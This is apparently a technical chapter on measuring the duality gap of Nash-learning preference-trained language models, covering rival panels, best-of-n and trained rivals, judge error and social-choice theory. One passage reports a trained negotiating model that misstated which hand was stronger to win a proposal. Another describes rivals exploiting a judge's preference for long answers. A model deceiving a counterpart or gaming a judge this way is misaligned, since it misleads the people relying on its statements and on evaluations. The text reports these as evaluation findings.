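The easiest test uses a panel of existing models. Each one answers the same prompts as π, and a judge compares the answers. Munos and colleagues did this for 14 models trained to summarise posts, with PaLM 2, a large Google language model, as the judge. The table shows the lower bounds on the gap that their win rates imply. "MD1" is the version of Nash-MD whose training opponent is mostly the current policy, with a weight of one eighth on the reference model.

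| Policy | Strongest rival in the panel | Its win rate | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | RLHF | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| Best response to the starting model | RLHF | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| RLHF | MD1 | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Self-play | MD1 | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| MD1 | none wins | at most 47.0% | 0 |

The panel is informative about the weaker policies but gives no positive lower bound on MD1's gap. MD1's 13 opponents are all the starting model or its descendants, and most were trained by similar methods, so they may share MD1's weaknesses.

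Overall win rates can also miss a strong rival that combines models already in the panel. Suppose one model beats π on 80% of coding prompts and 20% of other prompts, while another does the reverse, and half the prompts are about coding. Each model wins 50% overall, but a rival that uses the first for coding and the second for everything else wins 80%, so the gap is at least 0.6. Breaking down the results by type of prompt can reveal such a rival.

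### What can 400 comparisons show?

Suppose a rival wins 220 of 400 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 50.1% to 59.9%. The gap is twice the win rate's excess over 50%, so the estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. Reducing that standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 comparisons.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If they come from 100 prompts with four comparisons each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 3.4 points. A common remedy is to compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts instead of single comparisons.

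Choosing the best of several rivals by their measured win rates causes a different error. Suppose 20 rivals are all exactly as good as π, and each plays 400 separate comparisons against it. The highest measured win rate will be about 54.7% on average, which gives an estimated gap of 0.09 even though the true gap against these rivals is zero. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of them reaches 55%.

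To correct this, the developer picks the rival with the best record, discards that record, and runs 400 more comparisons with new prompts and new responses, a small addition to the original 8,000. The chosen rival now wins 50% on average, and its chance of reaching 55% again is under 3%. Without fresh data, the developer should ignore any rival that wins less than about 57%, the threshold that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

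The correction works for strong rivals too. If one rival truly wins 56% and the other 19 win 50%, the developer picks the strong one in the first round about 70% of the time. Otherwise the developer tests a weaker rival, and the resulting bound is lower but still valid.

Picking a different rival for each prompt makes the bias far worse. With 20 rivals equal to the model and one comparison per rival on each prompt, at least one rival wins on almost every prompt. A developer who reuses those comparisons to score the chosen rivals would report a win rate of nearly 100% for them.

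### Picking the best of many samples

A developer can build a stronger rival without training anything, by generating many responses and keeping the best:

1. For each prompt, draw n candidate responses from the reference model, from π itself or from any other model.
2. Draw a few responses from π, and have the judge estimate each candidate's win rate against them.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest estimate and compare it with *new* responses from π.

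Step 3 needs new responses even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose π follows the Nash policy in the A/B/C example, and step 2 uses just one of its responses. The rival then picks C if that response is A, A if it is B, and B if it is C. It appears to win 70% of the time when scored against that same response, but it wins exactly half the time against new ones.

This rival takes little compute and is often strong, but it can only use responses in the sample. Suppose the source model gives G, the unbeatable response from the earlier example, once in 1,000 answers. A sample of 64 includes G only 6.2% of the time. The best-of-64 rival therefore wins about 53% of comparisons, while a rival that always gave G would win nearly all of them.

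In a related test from SPPO's results, PairRM, the small preference model used in training, picked the best of 16 answers from the final Mistral model. This raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%, so the policy could apparently still improve just by choosing better among its own answers. But the win rate was measured against GPT-4 Turbo, not the SPPO policy, so this result does not bound the gap.

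### A shortcut for the regularised gap

With a KL penalty, a developer can estimate the gap without searching for a rival. The formula for the best response is already known, and substituting it into the penalised payoff gives, for each prompt,

exploitability(π) = β log(average of exp(P(y ≻ π) / β)) + β KL(π, π_ref) − 1/2

where the average is over responses y drawn from the reference model. In the A/B/C example with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, consider the uniform policy. The win rates of A, B and C against it are 0.433, 0.467 and 0.6, which gives an exploitability of 0.0275 and a regularised gap of 0.055, as found earlier.

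For a language model, the average is hard to estimate when β is small, because one response can have up to e^(1/β) times the weight of another, or about 10⁴³ times at β = 0.01. If the sample misses a rare response that wins often, the estimate will be too low. Noise in the individual win rates makes it too high. If each win rate has a standard error of s, the estimated exploitability is too high by roughly s²/(2β), which is 0.05 when s and β are both 0.1.

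So the shortcut is practical mainly under a strong penalty.

### Solving the game among a fixed set of policies

A developer who has win rates for every pair of policies in a panel (91 pairs for fourteen policies) can treat each policy as a single move and solve the resulting small game. The solution is a mixture of these policies that no member of the panel beats.

This reveals cycles among the policies and, when a cycle exists, produces a mixture that is harder to beat than any of its members. In the panel of Munos and colleagues, MD1 beat every other model, so the solution is MD1 alone. Using a mixture of rivals doesn't improve the bound for any particular policy, because the mixture never does better against that policy than the best rival in it.

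Noise can make policies appear to beat one another in a cycle. In the same table, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one of the averaged policies 51.2%, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0%. A developer comparing only these three would find an equilibrium with weights of 36%, 30% and 33%, respectively. But each win rate has a standard error of 1.1 points, so all three could be ties. By construction, the equilibrium mixture has no gap within the panel, so testing it requires fresh comparisons too.

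### Training a rival against the frozen policy

The test that takes the most compute is to train a new model to beat π. The developer freezes π and fine-tunes a language model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's verdict as the reward. Because π is fixed, this is an ordinary training problem, without the cycling that self-play can cause. The developer then measures the new model's win rate against π on new prompts.

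Researchers have used trained opponents in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate opponent for each seat against fixed versions of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing. In a small three-player game, the opponents' average reward dropped to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. These versions were still exploitable because the reward stayed above zero.

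*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test closer to preference training. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to negotiate against a much larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B. The small model did badly at first but began exploiting the large one after about 50 training steps. In some conversations it misstated which hand was stronger while making a proposal in its own favour. Another rival failed to exploit an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and learned to cooperate instead.

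Neither game is a preference game, so the rewards don't translate into duality gaps. But the negotiation result shows why a failed search is weak evidence, since a developer who had stopped after 30 steps would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was hard to exploit.

Munos and colleagues trained one such rival in a preference game, though they intended it as a baseline, not to measure the gap. They trained this "best response" policy for 10,000 steps against the frozen starting model. PaLM 2 preferred it to the starting model 94.3% of the time, but preferred the RLHF policy to the starting model 99.0% of the time. The RLHF policy therefore gave the better bound, even though it never trained against the starting model. Either the rival's training fell short or the KL penalty limited it. A developer should therefore try the panel and the best-of-n rival as well as a trained one, and report the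 highest win rate that holds up in fresh comparisons.

### What the main papers report

Papers on Nash training usually report the win rates of several policies against each other, scores against one fixed baseline, or both. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks that use a fixed baseline. MNPO trains a policy against several opponents at once.

| Method | Mutual win rates | Judge of those | Fixed-baseline scores |
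|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 14 policies | training judge and PaLM 2 | none |
| SPPO | successive rounds of SPPO, DPO and IPO | training judge | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| INPO | none in the main results | – | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| COMAL | 8 policies | training judge | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| MNPO | none in the main results | – | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |

Win rates between models give a lower bound on the gap. None of these tables includes a rival trained against the finished policy, so the bounds could be far below the true gap. The SPPO table does show that the last SPPO model has a positive gap in the training game, since PairRM preferred the last IPO model to it.

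Scores against a fixed baseline can be misleading, as the A/B/C example shows. Suppose the baseline always answers B:

| Policy | Win rate against the baseline | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 0.8 |
| Uniform | 53% | 0.2 |
| Nash | 50% | 0 |
| Always C | 40% | 0.2 |

The policy with the best score has the largest gap, because C beats it 90% of the time. The Nash policy only ties with the baseline.

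A later COMAL experiment shows a milder version of this problem in real models. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, using an equal mixture of two reward models as the judge for both training and evaluation.

| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Strongest rival's win rate against it | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 94.2% | 60.3% | 0.21 |
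| IPO, one round | 93.0% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| INPO | 92.9% | 64.2% | 0.28 |
| DPO, one round | 92.4% | 78.6% | 0.57 |
| COMAL | 90.4% | none wins | 0 |

COMAL did worst against the starting model but beat every other policy. On Arena-Hard, a separate test judged by GPT-4, iterative IPO scored 43.8% and COMAL 41.3%. Liu and colleagues point out that a benchmark with one fixed opponent doesn't fully match COMAL's objective. That is fair, but the judge changed as well as the opponent, and a difference of 2.5 points on 500 prompts could easily be noise.

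Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal. MPO won less often than Nash-MD against the reference model, yet consistently beat Nash-MD head to head. This can happen even when a Bradley–Terry reward explains every preference, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as non-transitive behaviour. Scores against a weak baseline mostly measure how often a policy gives a poor answer. Suppose the reference model's answers have a reward of 0, one policy's answers always have a reward of 3, and another policy's answers have a reward of 4 in 70% of cases and 1 in the rest. The first policy beats the reference model 95% of the time and the second does so 91% of the time, but the second beats the first 55% of the time.

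Many of the published differences are also small compared with their noise. MNPO scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 56.1%, but the benchmark has 805 prompts, so each score has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

### Three sources of error

The win rate a developer reports differs from the best rival's true win rate for three reasons. The developer uses a limited number of comparisons (sampling error), tests a rival weaker than the best one (search error), and relies on a judge whose preferences differ from people's (judge error).

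Search, judge and sampling errors can combine. Suppose a policy always answers A, and C beats A 90% of the time. The developer tests the policy only against the uniform rival, whose true win rate is 56.7%. The judge wrongly gives C only an 80% chance against A, which lowers the rival's win rate to 53.3%, and the sample happens to show 55%. This estimate is 35 points below C's true win rate. Search error lowers it by 33.3 points and judge error by 3.3, while sampling error raises it by 1.7. More comparisons would reduce only the sampling error.

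Judge error can be large. In the experiments of Munos and colleagues, the preference model used in training favoured self-play over RLHF 74.1% of the time, while PaLM 2 favoured it only 48.9% of the time. The first figure is labelled a penalised preference, so the KL penalty may explain part of the difference, although its weight was only 0.008. Switching from the training model to PaLM 2 also reduces the lower bound on RLHF's gap from 0.54 to 0.20. Both judges stand in for people, and the training model agreed with human labels on about 78% of a high-confidence test set.

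Judge errors can shrink or inflate the estimated gap, depending on whether they are random or systematic. If a judge reverses people's verdicts at random in 22% of comparisons, a true win rate of 90% appears as 72%, and the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.45, which hides some of the model's exploitability. Systematic errors can create apparent exploitability. If the judge favors long answers, for example, a rival can learn to win by writing them.

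Systematic errors in the judge are especially harmful when the rival is trained, because training rewards any response the judge prefers, including responses that people would reject. The rival's win rate then gives a valid lower bound on the gap in the judge's game but may be uninformative about the gap under human preferences.

The solution is to use the cheap judge to search for a rival to π, then have people label fresh comparisons between the two. The judge's verdicts can also reduce the number of human labels needed, if the developer uses the labels to correct the judge's average. If π and the rival are evenly matched, and the developer has unlimited verdicts and weights them optimally, a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time reduces the number of labels needed by about a third, and one that agrees 95% of the time reduces it by about 80%.

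### Finding comparisons where the judge may be wrong

Human labels can also improve the judge if people label the comparisons it gets wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained language models to find such comparisons. They first trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts. They used the variance of the five predictions as a sign of possible error, because when the models disagree about a probability, at least some of them must be wrong.

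The search is a game between two language models. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. The Follower's training rewards disagreement among the five preference models about which answer is better, while the Leader's training penalises it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying, whereas a rival in the preference game does not.

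The researchers used labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead of from people. On held-out comparisons, the average prediction of the five models was wrong 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 40.6% on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most and 8.0% on the tenth where they disagreed least. Disagreement therefore helps identify likely errors, but it can't reveal mistakes that all five models share, such as favoring long answers.

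A simpler signal, how close the average prediction is to 50%, worked better on the same data. Among the tenth of comparisons where it was closest, the error rate was 47.5%. But this signal makes a poor training objective, because the Follower can maximise it by copying the Leader's answer.

The table compares the two models before and after training. After training, they produced many more comparisons with high disagreement, meaning disagreement above the level that only one in ten comparisons exceeded before training.

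| Share of generated comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong preference | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong preference at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training roughly doubled the number of confirmed errors with high disagreement, but it lowered the overall error rate. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to errors above the disagreement threshold.

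Training looks less useful when labels are the main expense. After training, 29.7% of the high-disagreement comparisons were errors. Dividing 4.4 by 10.0 suggests that about 44% were errors before training. So a developer who generates many comparisons with the untrained models and labels only those with high disagreement would find more errors per label. The trained models need to generate fewer comparisons to find each error, but generating text usually costs much less than human labelling.

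Some errors also affect the duality gap more than others. As shown earlier, the most important comparisons are between the policy's likely responses and their strongest challengers, and disagreement alone doesn't identify these. Formenti and colleagues describe a variant that also rewards the Follower when a chosen preference model prefers its answer to the Leader's. If the Leader is a frozen copy of the policy under test, this variant would look for responses that seem to beat the policy but whose win is uncertain. These responses are worth sending to human labelers, because each label either confirms a weakness in the policy or corrects a mistake in the judge.

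The researchers report that this variant finds about as many high-disagreement comparisons as the original. They have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes a preference model harder to exploit, and their experiments used models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

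## Does a small gap mean a well-aligned model?

If a developer could measure the duality gap exactly, with people as judges, and found it close to zero, Cai and colleagues would call this a "formal certificate of approximate alignment". The result would show that no rival model could win much more than half of its comparisons with the developer's model. Whether that amounts to alignment depends on whether the equilibrium is a good way to settle disagreements between people. Voting theorists, who call the equilibrium a maximal lottery, have studied this question for decades.

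### What the equilibrium gets right

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a question about favourite colours to argue for the equilibrium. Three out of five people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy always answers blue.

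A reward fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks red first instead, because everyone prefers red to green, which gives red the highest average win rate. Without green, the same method would rank blue first. Adding green therefore changes whether red or blue ranks higher, even though nobody prefers green to red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. The model trained with RLHF learned to answer red when green was an option and blue when it wasn't. The model trained with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, learned to answer blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. One-word answers are far easier than real text, but they let the researchers know the right answer in advance.

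The paper also proves that Nash learning finds the maximal lottery even if some people have no preference between two responses, as long as those people choose at random. Kenneth Arrow showed that no ordinary voting rule can meet all of his conditions for fairness. The paper cites a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of those conditions that allows random outcomes.

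When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium includes only responses in the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. In the running example, this set is A, B and C. If we add two responses, D and E, that each lose to A, B and C by 49% to 51%, and D always beats E, then D has the highest average win rate, 0.59, compared with 0.56 for C. A reward fitted to evenly sampled comparisons would score D highest even though A, B and C all beat it, while the Nash policy never gives D or E.

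The proof is short. Take a policy that sometimes answers from outside the Smith set, and a rival that copies only its answers from inside. The rival ties on average with the policy's inside answers and beats the outside ones, so it wins more than half the time, and the policy isn't an equilibrium. (If the policy has no inside answers, any response in the set beats it.)

Near-duplicates don't change the equilibrium either. Exact copies of B share its probability of 4/7, as shown earlier. If a copy has a typo, so that it loses to B by 49% to 51% but does as well as B against A and C, the Nash policy never outputs it, and B keeps all 4/7.

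An exact equilibrium has these properties, but a policy with a small gap may lack them. A policy that always answers D has a gap of only 0.02, because D loses so narrowly. The proof above does limit how often a policy can answer from outside the Smith set. If every response in the set beats every response outside it with a probability of at least 1/2 + m, the policy can answer from outside at most gap/(2m) of the time. With a gap of 0.1 and wins of at least 70%, that is at most 25% of the time. So a small gap limits how often a policy gives responses that lose by a wide margin, but it can still allow responses that lose narrowly.

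### How accurate do the preferences have to be?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked what happens if the payoff is some function Ψ of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. Ψ could be a deliberate choice, such as the log-odds, or it could describe the errors of a learned preference model. Assuming that no two responses tie, they prove two exact conditions:

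- The equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2 and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above it.
- If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium always stays in the Smith set if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2 and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

The first condition is easy to meet because the preference model only has to put each majority on the correct side. A model that turns every 90% into 51% still leads to the right winner. The log-odds meet both conditions, so the equilibrium stays within the same group of responses, although the weights on those responses change.

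The second condition requires opposite probabilities to sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, because their output can depend on which response comes first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and D loses to all three by 49% to 51%. A biased model lowers the first response's win probability, so that 90% becomes 80%, 10% becomes 0% and 49% becomes 48%. An even mixture of A, B and C then appears to win only 43% of the time against any of them, while D appears to win at least 48% of the time against everything. The first player's equilibrium policy is therefore to always answer D, even though D loses to every other response. A developer can prevent this by scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

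### Strong feelings and minorities

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response X to response Y, and X is a serious problem for the other 40%. The Nash policy always answers X and has a gap of zero. Many people would call that a bad outcome, but it doesn't affect the gap because comparisons record only which response someone chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

The strength of people's preferences affects the labels only when people who care less also choose less consistently. For example, if those with the slight preference pick X only 55% of the time, while the others nearly always pick Y, then Y wins 67% of comparisons and becomes the equilibrium. But people can have a slight preference and still choose consistently, as in the earlier example of a spelling mistake.

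A second reply is that every method that learns only from comparisons has this problem. No such method can distinguish two populations that give the same labels, even if only one contains a desperate minority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that maximal lotteries are optimal in a precise sense that concerns lost welfare. That is a reason to prefer them to other rules for combining comparisons, but it doesn't supply the missing information. A developer needs another source for that, such as ratings of harm or fixed rules about what the model must not do.

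Losing is worse for a minority when it is always the same people, but the duality gap doesn't measure this. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer to 100 questions, each of which splits people 60 to 40. Its duality gap is zero regardless of who is in the minority. If the 40% are different people each time, chosen at random, everyone gets their preferred answer about 60 times. If they are always the same people, they never get theirs.

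*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead proposes population-proportional alignment, in which each group influences the policy according to its size. In the example, the model would answer X 60% of the time and Y 40%. A rival policy that always answers X beats this one 54% of the time, so the gap is 0.08. A developer might well accept that gap for fairness. Reducing it to zero would then make the model worse by the developer's own standard.

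Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, choosing the right payoff can't guarantee that the game produces such a policy. They call the goal *preference matching*, meaning that the policy's probabilities equal those of a target that fully reflects the diversity of people's preferences. They show that no smooth and learnable mapping from pairwise preferences to payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to the target, even when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

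The result concerns the game without a penalty. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium can match preferences in at least one case, when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the payoff is the log-odds, the reference model is uniform, and β = 1. Each response then has probability proportional to exp(reward), which is exactly 60% for X and 40% for Y. Using payoffs alone is therefore the obstacle, and a developer who wants proportional answers has to choose the penalty to produce them.

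Another option is to show each user several responses and let them pick. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a suitable policy offering k responses can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), which is 90% for nine responses. Repeated sampling from the Nash policy has no such guarantee. In the example, all nine samples would be X, so the 40% of users who prefer a different response still couldn't choose it.

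Cai and colleagues list other methods that combine different groups' interests through bargaining or a measure of social welfare. These methods improve fairness, but their results depend strongly on which measure the developer picks. A developer who uses the equilibrium instead does not have to pick a measure, but still makes a moral choice by counting every comparison equally.

### Other objections to the equilibrium

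**It may give different people different answers.** In the A/B/C example, two users with the same question could get B and C. That hardly matters for a poem, but it does for advice about medication. Without ties, the equilibrium is random only when no response beats all the others, so the randomness reflects disagreement between the judges. A developer who needs consistency can have the model always answer C and accept that a rival could win 60% of the time. The developer can also draw one response at random for each user and keep it fixed. If the draw is independent of the user's tastes, win rates across users and the gap stay the same.

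**It depends on whose preferences the developer pools.** Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people. The first always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent about all other pairs. The table shows how a small change in the groups' sizes affects the two methods if the reward comes from evenly sampled comparisons.

| Group sizes | Reward-based policy | Nash policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
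|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | always y₁ | (34%, 34%, 32%) |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | always y₂ | (33%, 33%, 34%) |

Munos and colleagues count the smooth change as an advantage of the equilibrium, and here it is one. But the equilibrium can also change abruptly. With only two responses, it switches completely from one to the other when support for the second rises from 49% to 51%, so how a developer recruits labellers can decide the outcome.

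Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that the labellers must represent the population. They add that preferences change over time and that the right answer may depend on the setting, since a joke that suits a comedy show may not suit an office. Computing the gap separately for each group is a partial remedy. In the example above, a model that always answers X has a gap of 0 for the whole population but a gap of 1 among the 40% who prefer Y.

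A small gap is worth knowing about even though users rarely see what a rival policy would have said. If a rival wins 70% of comparisons, there is a specific change to the model that most of the judges would welcome. A small gap means that no such change exists, whether or not anyone ever builds the rival.

This reply works less well for individual answers. In the earlier A/B/C example, whichever answer the Nash policy gives, someone who sees it can find a replacement that beats it 70% of the time. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that most people would be content with the answer they got, or that the answer is true or safe. If most judges prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, the equilibrium policy gives the mistake.

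### How often do preferences form cycles?

If there is nearly always one response that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), many of the techniques for finding mixed equilibria are unnecessary. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The most relevant result so far is from *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, where at least 73.8% of the samples of 64 responses had a Condorcet winner. A preference model judged the responses, which all came from one language model, so the figure could be quite different for people comparing more varied responses.

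Counting cycles in ordinary preference data would overstate how common real cycles are. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly and the three rewards are spaced one point apart, the labels form a cycle about 13% of the time. Researchers need many labels for each pair to show that a cycle is real.

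The equilibrium uses only responses in the Smith set, so cycles among poor responses outside it have no effect. A sample of 64 responses contains 41,664 groups of three, and some of those could easily form cycles. How often no response beats all the others, as in the 73.8% figure, is therefore a more useful statistic than the total number of cycles.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

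A preference model that takes both responses as input needs a separate call for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) proposes a model that processes each response once and turns it into a vector. In the simplest version, the vector is an arrow of length one in a plane, and the log-odds that one response beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the probabilities that each response beats the other always sum to one, as the Smith set condition requires. Vectors with more dimensions can represent any set of preferences among a fixed list of responses.

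Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four datasets that they built from UltraFeedback responses to contain cycles. In one dataset, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any reward-based ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, which limits accuracy to 67%. The test pairs were new, but they came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

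The results on ordinary data are mixed. RewardBench is a benchmark of comparisons in which one response is known to be better.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General model, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The gain is large for the small model and slight for the bigger one, and choosing the best of four vector lengths by benchmark score somewhat inflates the general model's results. The tasks that benefit also vary. Ye and colleagues found that a general model had its biggest advantage in reasoning. Here, the 8-billion-parameter reward model was as good at reasoning as any version of the general model, and the gains came in chat.

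Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model as judges to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with two training methods and two sizes of judge. After three rounds, the models trained with the general judge had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But their answers were longer, and after correction for length they were behind in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. These are early results with small models, and they don't yet show that a more flexible judge produces a better policy.

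### What if one response usually wins?

If cycles are rare, the Nash policy usually gives a single response, and reward-based training loses less by ignoring cycles. But reward-based training can still lead to the wrong response if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The colour example has no cycle, yet the fitted reward is highest for red, even though blue beats red 60% of the time.

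The data can correct this, because the fitted reward puts blue first once green makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons from the current model may reach that point without trying, because training makes green rarer. The equilibrium's advantage over repeated reward-based training is therefore probably smaller than the colour example suggests.

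Even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the two goals can conflict when a developer restricts the policy, as in the earlier example from Munos and colleagues. The policy with the highest average reward (Elo score, in chess terms) gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third, but it narrowly loses to always giving the third, with a gap of about 0.01. The conflict is larger if the rewards are 0, 10 and 3. Always giving the third response then beats the same mix 64% of the time, although its average reward is still lower, 3 compared with 3.33. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can restrict the policy in much the same way, so the conflict can arise in ordinary training.

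Which policy is better depends on the purpose. The one with the higher average reward gives an outstanding answer a third of the time and a poor one otherwise, while the one with the higher win rate always gives a decent answer.

### A game with more than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single opponent can't represent a population with many kinds of preferences. In their game, n policies each answer the prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred to all the others together, minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

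They also redefine the duality gap as the most that one player could gain by switching policy while the other n − 1 stay fixed. When there are two players and the opponent is a copy of the policy, this gain is the exploitability, which is half the duality gap used so far.

Adding players can change which policy counts as aligned. Suppose 40% of people rank X first and Z second, 35% rank Y first and Z second, and 25% rank Z first. Z beats X with 60% and Y with 65%, so always answering Z has a gap of zero in the two-player game. Now suppose three policies answer and each person picks a favourite. If all three answer Z, each wins a third of the time. A player who switches to X wins 40%, so the multiplayer gap is about 0.07. The two-player game rewards a compromise that a majority prefers to each alternative, while the three-player game also rewards a response that a large minority ranks first.

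However, the paper's algorithm uses a simpler game. Its basic update uses the average pairwise win rate against the opponents. If all the players start from the same policy, they stay identical, and the update is exactly the multiplicative-weights update from two-player self-play. The equilibrium is then the same as in the two-player game, so adding players doesn't change the goal.

In practice, MNPO uses earlier versions of the model as opponents, which may stabilize training. But the gap is then informative only if the opponents are strong. Against opponents that answer A, B and C equally often, a model that always answers C has a multiplayer gap of zero, even though B beats C 60% of the time. MNPO also has a version for judges with different preferences, the situation that motivates the paper, but its developers say this version has no formal guarantee.
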